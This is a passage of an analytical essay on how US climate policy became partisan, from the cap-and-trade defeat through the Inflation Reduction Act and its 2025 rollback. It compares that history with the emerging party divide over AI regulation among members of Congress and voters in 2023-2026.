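Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, accepted climate science. He voted against Waxman–Markey but proposed a carbon tax that would fund a payroll tax cut, so it would not have broken the pledge. In June 2010 he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, 71% to 29%.

Republicans often cite Inglis's defeat as proof that supporting climate action will lose them their seats. Climate was probably only one cause. Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and told constituents to stop watching the Fox host Glenn Beck. Skocpol lists him with several other Republicans whom the Tea Party removed in 2010, including Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, who was removed for reasons other than climate policy.

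Mike Castle of Delaware is a clearer example, because he had voted for Waxman–Markey. But he lost his Senate primary in September 2010, two months after the Senate dropped the climate bill, so his defeat can't have frightened senators into dropping it. He was the only one of the eight Republican supporters to lose a primary that year. Mark Kirk of Illinois won a Senate seat after promising to vote against cap and trade in the Senate, and five others kept their House seats. The eighth, John McHugh of New York, had left Congress to become secretary of the army. The punishment was less consistent than politicians came to believe, but they could hardly ignore a 42-point defeat.

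#### Lindsey Graham

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the Senate sponsors' best hope. He had voted against McCain–Lieberman in 2003, but in autumn 2009 he began writing a bill with Lieberman and John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat. A county Republican party in his state censured him for it that November.

Graham withdrew in late April 2010, complaining that Democratic leaders planned to take up immigration first. Skocpol considers this a pretext. Graham had won reelection in 2008 and wouldn't face voters again until 2014, and none of the Tea Party's famous primary victories had happened yet, so fear of losing his seat is a weaker explanation for him than for McCain. Still, he would have needed other Republicans to join him, and none had. An explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that week also made it harder to offer new offshore drilling in exchange for votes.

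#### The leaked emails

In November 2009 someone published thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Skeptics said the emails showed researchers manipulating data, though later inquiries found no fraud. The share of Republicans who believed in warming had already fallen to 35% a month earlier, so the leak can't have caused that decline, but it may have made doubt more respectable among politicians. By the 2010 campaign, 19 of the 20 serious Republican challengers for the Senate said climate science was inconclusive or wrong, according to a count Skocpol quotes.

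### Skocpol's account of the defeat

Skocpol blames both the advocates' opponents and the advocates' own strategy. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of more than two dozen corporations and several large environmental groups, ran the main campaign for cap and trade. It spent two years negotiating a detailed plan, which it published in January 2009. Its members assumed that if big companies supported a climate bill, some Republicans would too.

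Skocpol sees two faults in this approach. First, the companies had less to lose than the environmentalists. A utility could help write the plan and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups needed an agreement, so they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets. Second, business leaders no longer had enough influence over Republicans. David Roberts, a climate writer, agreed in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* that the radicalization of the conservative movement was the root problem.

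Skocpol compares this with the campaign for health care reform. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years, much of it on organizing in the districts of Democratic members of Congress. Climate groups had far more money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year, but it spent most of that on advertisements with vague messages about jobs and energy independence. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts and took the Democrats' 60th Senate seat. Health care groups then pressed nervous Democrats to pass the bill, while climate advocates had no comparable organization.

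Skocpol wanted future advocates to support "cap and dividend", which would auction the permits and send the money to households, giving ordinary people a payment to defend.

### Replies to Skocpol

Eric Pooley, a journalist who had written a book about the campaign, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. By then he worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the partnership, so he was defending his employer. Pooley agreed that advocates had no plan for the Tea Party. But he argued that the alliance with business was the main reason the bill passed the House, and that the alliance was never supposed to win the Senate alone. Advocates had also tried to recruit unions, veterans and churches, with little success. He blamed the bill's failure more on the recession, Obama's choice to put health care first, and the oil companies, which began seriously opposing the bill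 only after the House vote.

Writing in Grist, Roberts objected to the comparison itself, pointing out that the health care campaign didn't win over a single Republican senator. It held together Democrats who already wanted a law. Democrats from coal and oil states didn't want a cap on carbon, so a climate bill needed Republicans, and no grassroots group had shown that it could win their votes. In an earlier article, *Is cap-and-trade to blame for the death of the climate bill*, Roberts (2010) wrote that activists would have had to create "a credible electoral threat in Nebraska and West Virginia". Roberts's objection seems to me the harder one to answer.

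Joe Romm, another climate writer, argued in Grist that the biggest mistake was accepting the filibuster. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass some laws with a simple majority. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, raised the idea for the climate bill in March 2009, but the heads of the Environmental Defense Fund and the utility Duke Energy argued against it. The White House secured the option for health care but not for climate.

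Reconciliation would have let Democrats pass a bill with a simple majority, even if they lost nine of their own senators. But in April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 against using it for cap and trade. Republicans held 41 seats, so at least 26 Democrats must have voted with them. Some may have been defending Senate procedure rather than opposing a carbon limit, but Obama would still have had to change many minds in his own party.

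Romm also faults Obama for never giving a major national speech on climate change. Skocpol doubts that a speech would have won over Republicans, and the evidence on out-group cues suggests it could have put some of them off. She notes that Obama helped secure the last votes in the House. When advocates asked for more help in the Senate, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans".

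The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail* gave a different reply, arguing that believing in global warming had no consequences for people until Obama seemed likely to act on it. This resembles solution aversion, and it fits the drop from at least 40 House Republicans who endorsed limits in 2007 to eight who voted for them in 2009. The drop was partly due to the 2008 election, in which Republicans lost more than 20 seats, many in moderate districts. The timing also fits voters less well than politicians, because much of the fall in Republicans' belief in global warming came before Obama took office.

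The critics are mostly right about why the bill failed in 2010. A majority of senators might have passed some limit on carbon, but the 60-vote rule let a united minority block it. Skocpol better explains why the minority was united and why Republicans didn't return to the issue when the economy recovered.

### Regional interests and party loyalty

In 2009 regional interests still divided Democrats much more than Republicans. About 17% of the Democrats who voted on Waxman–Markey broke with their party, compared with 5% of the Republicans. Seven of the eight Republican supporters came from coastal states, so geography mattered a little for Republicans too. But most Republicans from places with low emissions put party loyalty ahead of regional interests and voted no, although a carbon limit would have cost their constituents relatively little.

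As Republicans replaced Democrats in coal and factory districts, fewer representatives there had to choose between their party and local industry. Boucher had won valuable concessions for coal, but he lost his seat in November 2010 after 28 years in the House, in a campaign that focused on his vote for cap and trade. Opposing the bill didn't reliably protect Democrats either. Earl Pomeroy of North Dakota and Gene Taylor of Mississippi, two more of Grist's nine, both voted no and lost to Republicans. Voters in these districts had other reasons to reject Democrats that year, including the economy and the health care law.

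The statistical study by Cragg and colleagues may have underestimated how much local industries mattered, because it compared members with the same ideology. If districts with coal mines and factories elect conservatives partly because of those industries, then part of the effect attributed to ideology comes from regional interest.

The party divide therefore absorbed regional interests more than it weakened them. Coal and oil still had defenders in Congress, but fewer of them were Democrats with a reason to bargain over a climate bill. Joe Manchin was one of the remaining Democrats. He won a Senate seat in West Virginia in 2010 after running an advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. In 2022 Democrats needed his vote to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, and they got it by offering subsidies instead of a cap.

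## 2018–2026: the Green New Deal, federal climate spending and its rollback

After cap and trade failed in 2010, federal climate policy depended mostly on who was president. Barack Obama issued rules to limit emissions from cars and power plants, Donald Trump reversed many of them, and Joe Biden began restoring them in 2021. Activists on the left wanted Congress to do much more. Their proposal, the Green New Deal, was easier to explain than cap and trade and promised voters far more.

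### What the Green New Deal contained

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Green New Deal in the House on February 7, 2019. Edward Markey, by then a senator, sponsored it in the Senate. It was a nonbinding resolution, so passing it would not have created programs or taxes. It eventually had 102 sponsors in the House, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019).

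The Green New Deal resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H. Res. 109* (2019), called for a ten-year "national mobilization" and listed 14 projects, mostly environmental. The projects included getting all the country's electricity from clean sources, upgrading every existing building, investing in high-speed rail, and cutting pollution from farms and factories as far as technology allowed. A second list of 15 items, mostly economic and social, included a guaranteed job with a family-sustaining wage and paid vacations, stronger unions, and health care and housing for everyone.

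In the preamble, the sponsors explained why they had joined these subjects. They described the country as facing "several related crises", including falling life expectancy, stagnant wages and the greatest income inequality since the 1920s. They argued that climate change made existing injustices worse because it did the most harm to groups such as the poor, racial minorities and people in declining industrial and rural towns. Cutting emissions would also require transforming the economy, and the sponsors saw this as a chance to improve on the original New Deal and the mobilization for World War II, which had created a large middle class but left out many of the same groups.

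The combination also had a political rationale, because voters who cared little about the climate might still want a guaranteed job. But it gave conservatives who had nothing against solar panels many other reasons to object.

Republicans were eager to vote on the Green New Deal resolution. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, brought it to the floor on March 26, where 57 senators voted no and the other 43, all Democrats or their allies, voted "present". LegiScan's *US HR132* (2019) records that Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, filed a petition to force a vote in the House too.

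### The fall in Republican support

Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues surveyed registered voters in December 2018 and again about four months later for *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019). In December, 82% had heard nothing about a Green New Deal. By April, the share who had heard at least a little had risen from 17% to 58%, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019).

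The table gives the share of Republicans who supported the proposal, as reported in Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*

| Republican voters | December 2018 | April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservatives | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
| Watched Fox less often or never | 71% | 56% | −15 |

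Support among Democrats hardly changed. In April, 96% of liberal Democrats and 88% of moderate Democrats supported the Green New Deal. Only 4% of Republicans who had heard a lot about it were in favour, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*.

In the week before the Senate vote on the Green New Deal, Fox ran more prime-time segments about the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined. Gustafson and colleagues found that watching Fox predicted opposition to the plan even after they controlled for other explanations, though they acknowledged that Fox viewers may follow politics more closely and also hear about the plan from other sources.

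The same figures give a rough limit on Fox's direct effect. Regular viewers were 35% of Republicans, so support among all Republicans fell by about 21 points (0.35 × 32 + 0.65 × 15). If support had fallen only as much among regular viewers as among other Republicans, the overall drop would have been 15 points, so the extra drop among viewers accounts for about 6 of the 21 points. Fox's full influence was larger if its attacks also reached Republicans who rarely watched it.

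The December question also described a narrower plan than the one Democrats published in February. It mentioned clean electricity, better buildings, research and job training, but no job guarantee, health care or housing, and it named no party. The Yale researchers predicted at the time that Republican support would fall once voters learned that Democrats were behind the idea, according to DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019). Republican support did fall, but by April Republicans had learned about the sponsors and the added policies at the same time, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

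In 2021, McConnell surveyed 1,203 residents of rural counties in 11 western states for *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (2022). Everyone rated a policy to "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure", but only some people were told that it was called the Green New Deal. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive), the name lowered the average rating by 0.64 points. Republicans' average was 3.2 without the name and 2.4 with it, while Democrats' fell only from 6.2 to 6.0, which could have been chance. For another group, McConnell added a warning about local droughts, wildfires and heat waves, but it made little difference.

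The name may have reminded people of the health care and housing plans as well as of Democrats, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of party cues. Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell tried to reach took part. Still, Republicans were mildly opposed before they saw the name, which suggests that better branding would not have made the policy popular with them.

### Experiments on bundling

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found in an experiment that people supported a climate policy more when it came with affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee than when it came alone. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) report in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* that Democrats' support rose and Republicans' didn't change.

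This is compatible with the polarization that Gustafson and colleagues recorded. Suppose 35 of 50 Democrats and 15 of 50 Republicans support a climate policy on its own, so total support is 50% and the gap between the parties is 40 points. If adding a job guarantee wins over eight more Democrats and no Republicans, total support rises to 58% and the gap to 56 points. If it also drives away three Republicans, total support still rises, to 55%, and the gap grows to 62 points.

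Whether this is a good trade depends on how many votes a law needs. More enthusiastic supporters help a party that can pass a bill alone, but may not help one that needs Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. That party also loses the few Republicans it might have persuaded.

Marshall and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2021 with 2,521 adults, half of them liberal and half conservative. Participants rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity standard, either alone or with one addition. The researchers left out party labels and scored support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

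| Climate policies presented | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 0.27 |
| With social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| With roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| With a pause on new EPA regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

No addition to the package raised support. Social justice measures, such as a commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities, lowered support among conservatives and did not raise it among liberals. The pause on EPA regulations, which Marshall and colleagues included to please conservatives, halved the gap between the two groups only because liberals liked the package less. People seem to have reacted more strongly to the parts they disliked than to the parts they liked.

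This study conflicts with Bergquist's on the economic additions. Marshall and colleagues found a small rise among liberals and a smaller fall among conservatives, but neither was statistically significant. A modest gain from a job guarantee or minimum wage is therefore still plausible, and a large one less so. The evidence that additions about race and gender widen the gap is stronger, but each of these averages comes from only about 100 to 135 people, so that increase could also have been chance.

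### The Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. They used budget reconciliation, which they had ruled out for cap and trade in 2009. The Senate split 50–50 and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. The House vote was 220 to 207.

The Inflation Reduction Act made clean energy cheaper instead of making pollution more expensive. A company that built a $100 million solar farm could take $30 million off its taxes if it met standards for wages and apprenticeships, and another $10 million if it built in a community that had depended on coal or oil. People who bought an electric car could get up to $7,500. Forecasters initially put the climate and energy spending at about $370 billion over ten years, but most of the tax credits had no cap on their total cost.

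The law also bundled climate spending with lower drug prices, health insurance subsidies and a minimum tax on large corporations. Its provisions for oil and gas producers helped secure Senator Joe Manchin's vote, and Marshall and colleagues cite them as an example of bundling to win over legislators rather than the public.

Party loyalty explains Republicans' unanimous opposition at least as well as the theory of solution aversion does. If they had mainly disliked taxes and regulation, as that theory implies, subsidies should have attracted at least a few of them, although they could still object to the spending and the corporate tax.

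Democrats hoped that local investment would eventually protect the law. By most counts, around 80% of the investment companies announced in its first two years was for districts with Republican representatives. These places often had cheap land, strong wind or sun, and existing factories. In *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, Egan and Mullin noted that four Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, already had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity. They expected Republican politicians to face growing pressure from the companies and workers involved.

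In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal all the energy credits, because companies had already begun making investments that depended on them.

### What Congress repealed in 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. On July 4, 2025, Trump signed a tax and spending law that ended or shortened many of the credits. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, the same procedure Democrats had used to create the credits.

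| | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Up to $7,500 through 2032 | Ended September 30, 2025 |
| Rooftop solar for homeowners | 30% of the cost through 2032 | Ended December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Credits into the 2030s | Only if construction began by July 4, 2026, or the project is running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and batteries | Credits into the 2030s | Mostly kept, with limits on Chinese suppliers |
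| Fee on methane leaks from oil and gas | From 2024 | Postponed to 2034 |

The House passed the final version by 218 votes to 214. If two more Republicans had switched to no, the bill would have failed on a tie. The only Republicans who voted no were Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, whose main objections were to the deficit and to cuts in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Putting the repeal in the same bill as an extension of Trump's 2017 tax cuts helped it pass, because a Republican who voted no to save a battery factory would also have been voting to let most people's taxes rise.

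In 2025 Congress also revoked California's permission to phase out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. Thirty-five House Democrats voted for the measure, so the party wasn't completely united on climate policy even then.

### The endangerment finding and other executive actions

The Trump administration targeted the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, the EPA's "endangerment finding." In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA had to decide whether they endanger the public. The EPA concluded in 2009 that they do. Federal judges rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *The future of climate change regulation and litigation*.

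On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its endangerment finding for motor vehicles and repealed all federal limits on their greenhouse gases. Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement. But Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* that the EPA had removed passages disputing climate science from the final rule and relied on legal arguments. A future administration could easily reverse a scientific judgment, but if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow such limits, Democrats would need a new law to bring them back.

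The repeal took effect on April 20. States, environmental groups and some industry groups asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on November 19.

In September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of Biden's carbon limits for existing power plants. States and health groups are challenging that repeal separately. According to Jones, the Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeal, estimates that it could add 7.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2047. That would average roughly 360 million tons a year, about a quarter of what American power plants emit now. The estimate depends on how many coal plants would otherwise have closed or captured their emissions.

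Trump has also withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, for a second time. In January 2026 he announced that the country would leave the UN climate convention too. Senators of both parties had approved that treaty in 1992, so early bipartisan support doesn't protect a policy if one party later turns against it.

### Why local benefits gave limited protection

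Laws that one party passes alone can last. Obama's health care law, which no Republican had voted for, survived in 2017 when John McCain and two other Republican senators voted against a partial repeal. By then millions of people had insurance they would notice losing. The climate credits were less than three years old when Congress cut them, and most of the money went to companies. Many of the promised factories had not opened, and polls found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about the law that created the credits.

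Local interests did affect which parts survived. Nuclear power and battery storage had Republican defenders and kept most of their federal support. The House wanted to give wind and solar developers only 60 days to begin construction, but senators including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a state that gets more than half its electricity from wind, helped extend this to a year. Republicans bargained for local industries within their party's bill, but almost none voted against it.

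Grassley sponsored the original wind credit in 1992, and Republican Congresses repeatedly renewed it. It lasted more than 30 years, with a few lapses, mostly as a subsidy for farm states. Republicans voted to end it in 2025, after it had become part of Biden's climate law. Its association with Democrats may not be the main reason, since wind power had also become much cheaper and Trump dislikes turbines. But Iowa had more to lose from ending the credit in 2025 than in any year when Republicans renewed it.

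## 2023–2026: where the two parties stand on AI

Congress began paying close attention to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For about two years, Democrats and Republicans mostly worked together on AI, much as they had on the environment at the end of the 1980s. By the summer of 2026, most congressional Republicans who had taken a position were enthusiastic about AI and most Democrats were wary of it, though voters were much less divided.

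### The cooperative start

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed an independent federal body that would license companies building the most advanced models. In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed overseeing models that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or launch cyberattacks. Both proposals dealt with AI risk directly, but neither became law.

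In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force on AI with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published 85 recommendations at the end of the year. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, that all 24 members put their names to them. Recommendations require nothing of anyone until Congress turns them into law, so this agreement was a bit like the Senate's approval of the 1992 climate treaty. The House later voted 409 to 2 for a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but hardly anyone was prepared to defend such images.

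Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress".

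### The fight over state laws

States had been passing their own AI laws while Congress debated. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They added a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation to their tax and spending bill, which also cut the clean energy credits. The House passed the bill by one vote.

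Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband grants and then by shortening it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The parties agreed less than that vote suggests, because senators had many reasons for it. Some wanted to protect state laws on child safety or on copying musicians' voices, some objected to Washington overruling the states, and some gave up on the ban only when it was clearly going to lose. The Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate passed 95–0 in 1997 for similarly mixed reasons.

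After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do it by executive order. An order can't cancel a state law on its own, so the one he signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Some Republicans objected, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis. But unlike in 2024, a Republican who defends a state's AI law now has to disagree publicly with a Republican president.

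Trump's position has also moved a little. According to NOTUS, a June 2026 order added some oversight of AI companies, though he still generally opposed strict regulation.

### Members of Congress in June 2026

Mathur searched for public statements and bills on AI from every member of Congress and found enough to classify 256 members as generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

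These percentages are less reliable than they look, and Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their classification. Staff for many Democrats objected to the word "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that category. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" but replied with a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". The database covers about 134 Democrats, so these moves lowered the critical share by about 9 points. Without them, the Democrats would have been about as lopsided as the Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

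The database also covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress. Those who have said nothing about AI probably care less about it and may be less divided.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI risk is that the database measures attitudes to AI in general. A senator could count as critical for worrying about privacy, or for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws. Another could count as positive for wanting to speed up permits for power lines and data centers. We can't tell much from either position about whether the senator thinks advanced AI could escape human control. Some Republicans who want to build AI quickly may fear that it could, and Democrats who attack technology companies may not.

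None of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation, and Hawley remained one of the industry's loudest critics. Democrats had reasons not to become the anti-AI party, including worries about China and the money AI super PACs and donors were putting into the elections.

### Four things that can make a new issue partisan

Some states regulated AI well before Congress took much interest. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used that early period to study how the parties divide over a new issue. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings and votes.

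In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65% of all the legislators wanted to start regulating now. The parties differed over how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Senators had split in much the same way over binding climate limits in 1992. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part in the survey, so the true gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

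Jacobson and colleagues name four "partisan triggers", one of which is how politicians define the problem. In 2019, for example, Idaho considered a bill on software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped that requirement and argued that defendants should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The legislature passed the new version unanimously.

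The choice of policy tool can also split the parties. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. It passed easily with votes from both parties. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying on AI to choose whom to interview report applicants' race to the state. The measure had no penalty, and a Republican spoke for it, but a small group of Republicans voted against it as a burden on business.

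Who testifies also matters. In 2021 Colorado debated a bill on insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year a bill to restrict facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though it was stricter than the insurance bill. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sold the technology and had little experience of lobbying.

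Industry doesn't always push Republicans away from regulation. The main lobbyist for the Idaho bill represented bail insurers, who would lose business if software led judges to release more people without bail. The insurers had a commercial reason to support limits on AI, as DuPont did when it accepted limits on CFCs.

The last trigger is the existing policy area politicians attach the issue to. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police. If it had covered only the police, it might have become another argument about crime. In the survey, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

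Opponents can do the same in reverse. Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, complained to NOTUS that some Democrats thought "climate change concerns are more important than winning the AI race". If AI policy becomes part of the climate argument, the parties could divide over it as they have over climate.

The cases fit the theory, but we can't tell from them how much each trigger matters. The Colorado insurance bill involved a dispute over racial discrimination, a fight between business and civil rights groups, and an industry that the parties already disagreed about regulating. Any of these alone might have produced a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law, so they could have missed bills that a party fight killed. And the cases were about hiring, insurance, courts and policing. Legislators may not react the same way to a warning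 about losing control of AI, an issue on which neither party had a settled opinion.

The paper's most useful finding for the climate comparison is that early agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice requirement because they see it as approval for companies to use AI, while Democrats may accept it as a first step toward stricter rules. Both can vote for the requirement, but their agreement may end when someone proposes those stricter rules.

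### What voters thought in autumn 2026

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results by party. Other party results come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, and from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters reported in a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The last two rows of the table are from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

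| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Support stricter government regulation (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator, October) | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (online survey, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
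| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (online survey, September) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, so Republican voters hold quite different views from the Republicans they elect. The same people answered the questions in the last two rows, and the gap was 36 points when the question mentioned Trump and 7 points when it didn't. In a survey of this size, chance could account for nearly all of the 7-point gap, but not the 36-point one.

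A similar effect may explain a result from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 77% said yes, compared with 53% of Republicans. This 24-point gap is larger than Navigator's 13-point gap, possibly because respondents were judging a government's record instead of saying what they wanted.

On the AP-NORC question closest to AI risk, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed. That is encouraging, but it's easy to agree with a goal when the question doesn't mention a tradeoff. The parties did differ on how much the government should prioritize protecting the environment and competing with China.

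Many voters seem to take AI's danger to humanity seriously. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split on whether the country should slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. People who agree about the danger may therefore still divide by party over what to give up to avoid it.

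### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls in September 2026 appeared to disagree about which party had the advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats.

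Part of the difference may be chance. The Republican lead in the Times poll was within the margin of error, so Democrats could have been slightly ahead. But the bigger reason is probably that many people trust neither party on AI, and their answers depend on the options the pollster offers. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and most of the rest trusted both equally. When Fox News (2026) polled people in April, nearly everyone picked a party, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans.

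About 56% of respondents in the AP-NORC survey had no preference between the parties. If they had been made to choose, and 31 points had gone to the Republicans and 25 to the Democrats, Republicans would have led 52 to 48. With the opposite split, Democrats would have led 54 to 46. That 12-point swing in the lead would take about one in nine of these respondents changing their answer, which a small difference in the wording or the preceding questions could cause.

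The type of voter surveyed is a less likely explanation. Rasmussen polled likely voters, who tend to be older than the population, and in the Times poll the Democrats' lead on AI was largest among people under 30, at 32 points. Polling likely voters should therefore have helped the Republicans.

Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI yet. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. The Times poll showed Democrats ahead on every issue it asked about except AI, so voters' views on AI evidently did not just reflect their general opinion of the parties.

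### Comparing the gaps with climate's

How far along AI is depends on where one starts counting. Counting from when most people first heard of the problem, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 corresponds to James Hansen's testimony in 1988, and AI in 2026 is where climate was in 1992. Republican and Democratic voters were about equally worried about warming in 1990, so by this count AI would be polarizing faster.

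The gap between politicians suggests a slightly later date. If each member in the NOTUS database scored 100 for being critical of AI, 50 for being mixed and 0 for being positive, Democrats would average at least 72 and Republicans at most 23, a gap of around 50 points. On the League of Conservation Voters' environmental score, the gap in the House was 28 points in 1990 and 61 after the 1994 election. The comparison is crude, because the League scores votes and Mathur classified statements, but in both cases politicians had moved well apart while voters still mostly agreed.

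In polls of voters, AI resembles climate change at a still later date, the early 2000s. Most of the partisan gaps on AI are between 12 and 24 points, and the gap on Gallup's question about whether warming had begun was in that range then.

Gallup asked about a fact, though, while most of the AI polls ask what the government should do or how people feel. It is fairer to compare the regulation questions with environmental spending, where the gap was about 10 points before the mid-1990s. The gap of 13 to 19 points on AI regulation is only somewhat wider.

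The parties are also further apart on almost everything than they were in 1990, when a 15-point gap would have been a sign that something unusual had happened to the issue. A gap that size in 2026 may just reflect the parties' usual disagreement about regulation.

The direction of the gap is also fairly new. A 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, cited by Jacobson and colleagues, found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, but that there was no significant difference by party in whether people thought governing it was important. Democrats are now the more anxious party, so the early lean didn't last, as also happened with abortion.

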